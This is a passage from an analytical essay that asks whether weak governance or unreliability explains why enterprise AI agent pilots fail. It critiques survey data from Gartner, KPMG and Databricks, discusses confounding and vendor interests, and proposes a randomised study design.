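which gives about 82% for ten steps and 36% for 50. If a person checks the work after every ten steps, most mistakes can affect only a few later steps before someone has a chance to catch them. The person still has to notice them, of course.

Companies therefore often adopt step limits as a guardrail because their agents are unreliable. To judge how much a limit is due to unreliability, one can ask whether the company would remove it if the agent stopped making mistakes. A team that checks every ten steps because the plan tends to go wrong would probably remove the limit, but a bank that requires a person to authorise large payments might keep that requirement because it wants someone to be accountable for them.

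The limits that Pan and colleagues describe seem to be mostly of the first kind. They still show that governance can make up for some unreliability. A read-only agent that misdiagnoses a fault wastes an engineer's time, while the same agent with write access might break the system. Restricting its access could make it safe enough to use without improving the model. This is some of the best support for the governance claim, though it comes from interviews rather than a comparison of agents with and without such limits.

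The data are also about a year old, and models have improved since then. Some developers now let coding agents run for much longer. The figures therefore show how cautious companies were in 2025 more than what today's agents could do.

### What leaders worry about

People often cite surveys of leaders to support the claim that missing governance explains the failures. In Gartner's 2025 survey, 74% of leaders believed that agents gave attackers a new way into their organisation, and only 13% strongly agreed that they had the right governance structures to manage agents. Both figures show low confidence.

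Yet 75% were already piloting, deploying or using some kind of agent. Even if that included everyone in the confident 13%, the other 62% of respondents had gone ahead without strongly agreeing that their governance was right. Doubts about governance didn't stop companies from starting. The survey doesn't show whether those doubts stopped pilots from reaching production, because the 75% combines all three stages.

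KPMG's answers depend heavily on what counts as governance. In its survey from the third quarter of 2025, leaders named these barriers to their generative AI goals:

| Barrier | Share naming it |
|---|---|
| Quality of the organisation's data | 82% |
| Cybersecurity | 78% |
| Data privacy | 62% |
| Uncertainty about regulation | 43% |
| Lack of risk and governance processes | 35% |

Governance ranks last if it includes only the final row. But access limits and audit trails also address cybersecurity and privacy problems, so a broader definition would put governance near the top. The figures can therefore be used to argue that governance is the main barrier or a minor one, depending on the definition.

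A concern that leaders report isn't necessarily a cause of failure either. KPMG found that the share of organisations deploying agents rose from 33% to 42% in one quarter, and the share of leaders naming cybersecurity as a barrier rose too. Leaders may worry more about security because their agents have started doing real work.

The deployment figures are unstable. The share of companies reporting deployed agents fell from 42% to 26% in the last quarter of 2025, and KPMG's *Investment and AI Agent Deployment Surge as Execution Becomes the Differentiator* (2026) then put it at 54%. Companies can't easily remove and replace that many agents in six months. KPMG suggests that leaders adopted stricter definitions of an agent during 2025. Different people also probably answered each survey. Changes this large make it risky to attribute any one quarter's result to a change in governance.

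The same 2026 release, under the heading "Governance becomes a prerequisite for scale", reports that 91% of leaders expected security, privacy and risk to influence their AI strategies and that 63% required people to validate agents' outputs. Neither result shows that companies with better governance scaled more successfully. When KPMG asked what prevented leaders from demonstrating a return on AI, they most often named difficulty scaling use cases (65%) and skills gaps (62%). The share naming risks such as privacy and cybersecurity had fallen from 74% to 58%, according to KPMG's *AI Quarterly Pulse Survey* (2026).

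### The twelvefold difference at Databricks

Databricks has evidence that looks much stronger. It reports that companies using AI governance tools put over 12 times as many AI projects into production as companies that don't. SaaStr's *10 Interesting Learnings from Databricks' State of AI Agents 2026* calls this "the clearest proof point in the report". The figure comes from records of customers' activity on Databricks' platform, so it doesn't depend on executives remembering their projects correctly.

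But the figure compares numbers of projects rather than success rates, and Databricks doesn't report how many projects each group started. Suppose one company starts 120 pilots and puts 24 into production, while another starts five and puts two into production. The first has 12 times as many projects in production, but its success rate is 20%, compared with 40% for the second.

Databricks' comparison group is also unclear. SaaStr took it to be companies that don't use governance tools, while SiliconANGLE (2026) reported it as "the average firm". If that average covers all customers in the analysis, at most one in 12 could be using the tools. If exactly one in 12 were, those customers would account for every project in production.

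A bigger problem is that large, experienced companies probably buy more governance tools and also run more AI projects. This is confounding, where a third factor affects both things being compared. The invented figures below show how it could produce a twelvefold difference even if governance tools had no effect.

| Company size | Companies with tools | Companies without tools | Projects in production per company |
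|---|---|---|---|
| Large | 90 | 10 | 22 |
| Small | 45 | 855 | 1 |

Suppose large companies have 22 projects each and small companies have one, whether or not they use governance tools. If most companies with the tools are large, that group could average 15 projects. If nearly all companies without the tools are small, that group could average about 1.24, making the ratio about 12 to one. Databricks says its customers range from start-ups to some of the world's largest enterprises, and doesn't mention adjusting for size or experience.

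Causation may also run the other way, with companies buying governance tools after their AI systems succeed in production. Databricks' governance product, AI Gateway, lets companies set guardrails and limit how often software calls a model. A company with one small trial may not need it, but a company with 20 systems in use has a good reason to buy it. Databricks presumably has the dates needed to check which came first, and it could compare similar customers before and after some of them adopted the product.

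In the same report, customers who use evaluation tools, which test the quality of a system's output, put nearly six times as many projects into production as those who don't. This comparison has the same problems. The two figures don't show that governance is twice as useful as evaluation, especially since many companies probably use both.

Databricks' head of AI products, Craig Wiley, thinks the company's customer base is large enough to make the data broadly meaningful, although SiliconANGLE notes that the results can't be projected statistically to all enterprises. Having more than 20,000 customers reduces random error, but confounding would make the ratio just as misleading with a larger customer base.

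### Who benefits from each explanation

Databricks sells governance tools and KPMG sells advice about governance, so both gain if companies think a lack of governance is holding them back. Other explanations also fit what their proponents sell or develop. *The trust problem with agentic AI is really a data problem* (Hale, 2026) covers a report associated with Boomi, which sells software for connecting data and business systems. Project NANDA blames tools that don't learn, and it develops infrastructure for agents that might learn.

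These organisations' explanations can't all be the leading cause, though each organisation may believe its own and may have chosen its product because it saw the problem first-hand. Sellers also decide which questions to ask and which results to put in a headline. If a survey offers ten kinds of security concern and only one kind of poor fit, respondents will tend to report a lot of security concerns.

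Academic researchers have interests too. Employees of IBM and the bank Intesa Sanpaolo helped write *Measuring Agents in Production*, several technology companies supported the work with gifts, and the paper aims to identify problems for other researchers to study. I would still give it more weight than the vendors' reports, because it describes its sample and methods in far more detail and doesn't promote a particular product.

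### Causes that depend on each other

The evidence about reliability can still fit the governance claim, because a company can't show that an agent is reliable without records of what it did and whether it was right. If a refund agent makes 300 correct decisions in a row but nobody saves them, the finance department has no more reason to trust it than before. If the department then rejects the agent as unproven, a survey may record the cause as unreliability, even though the department rejected it because the records were missing.

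This reply applies best to agents that work well but whose owners can't prove it. Records don't fix a bad agent. If the refund agent gets one decision in five wrong, a complete audit trail will help the company cancel it sooner. Better governance could therefore increase the share of pilots that fail, while saving money and preventing accidents.

In other cases, a company could solve the problem in either of two ways. Suppose the refund agent makes mistakes in 3% of cases and can pay any amount. The finance department would accept it if the company cut the error rate to 0.5% or capped each payment at $50. The company does neither, and the pilot ends. Missing governance and unreliability both caused the failure, since fixing either one would have prevented it.

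If a researcher counted every cause of this kind across many pilots, the percentages could add up to far more than 100%. For example, governance might have saved 60% of the failed pilots, and better reliability 70%. Surveys that ask for a single biggest challenge can't measure this overlap. Because of the overlap, a company should care less about which cause is most common than about which fix takes less work. A payment cap might take an afternoon to add, while reducing errors from 3% to 0.5% might take months.

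### A study that could settle it

To find out why pilots fail, researchers would have to follow them from the start and record each one's purpose, cost, data quality, risk and existing controls, along with the company's size and AI experience. They might count a pilot as successful if people were still using the agent for real work 18 months later.

When a pilot ended, the researchers would promptly interview the developers, intended users, budget holder and security staff. They would interview each group separately because their accounts might differ. The developers, for example, might blame security staff for rejecting an agent that security staff considered unreliable. The researchers would also examine test results and any written refusal to approve the agent. Other researchers, who didn't know the study's hypothesis, could then judge whether a particular control would have saved the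 project.

This would give much better estimates of how often each cause occurs, but well-run companies might still have both better governance and better agents. To separate the two, researchers could randomly assign pilots to four groups. The first would receive a governance package with access limits, logging, rollback and help preparing for security review. The second would get help testing and improving the agent's accuracy, and the third would get both. The fourth would keep the company's usual controls, since removing basic protections for an experiment would be wrong.

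The results might look like this:

| Extra help | Still in use after 18 months |
|---|---|
| None | 25% |
| Governance | 27% |
| Reliability | 33% |
| Both | 50% |

In this invented example, governance adds two percentage points on its own and 17 when the pilot also gets help with reliability, which would support the idea that the causes interact. The original claim would look right if governance alone raised the share from 25% to 45% and help with reliability added little, and wrong if governance made no difference with or without that help.

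Detecting the interaction in the table with 80% probability would take about 300 pilots in each group, or 1,200 altogether. The study would need more if it assigned whole companies at random, which might be necessary because one team could share its new logging system with another. It would also have to track incidents, because a governance package that got more agents into production but caused more data leaks would not be a success.

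Such a study would be expensive, and companies might not want outsiders to record their failures. A large software provider could run a smaller version by offering its governance tools free to a random selection of new customers. The provider would need to count the pilots that customers start as well as those they finish, and agree to publish the result even if the tools made no difference.
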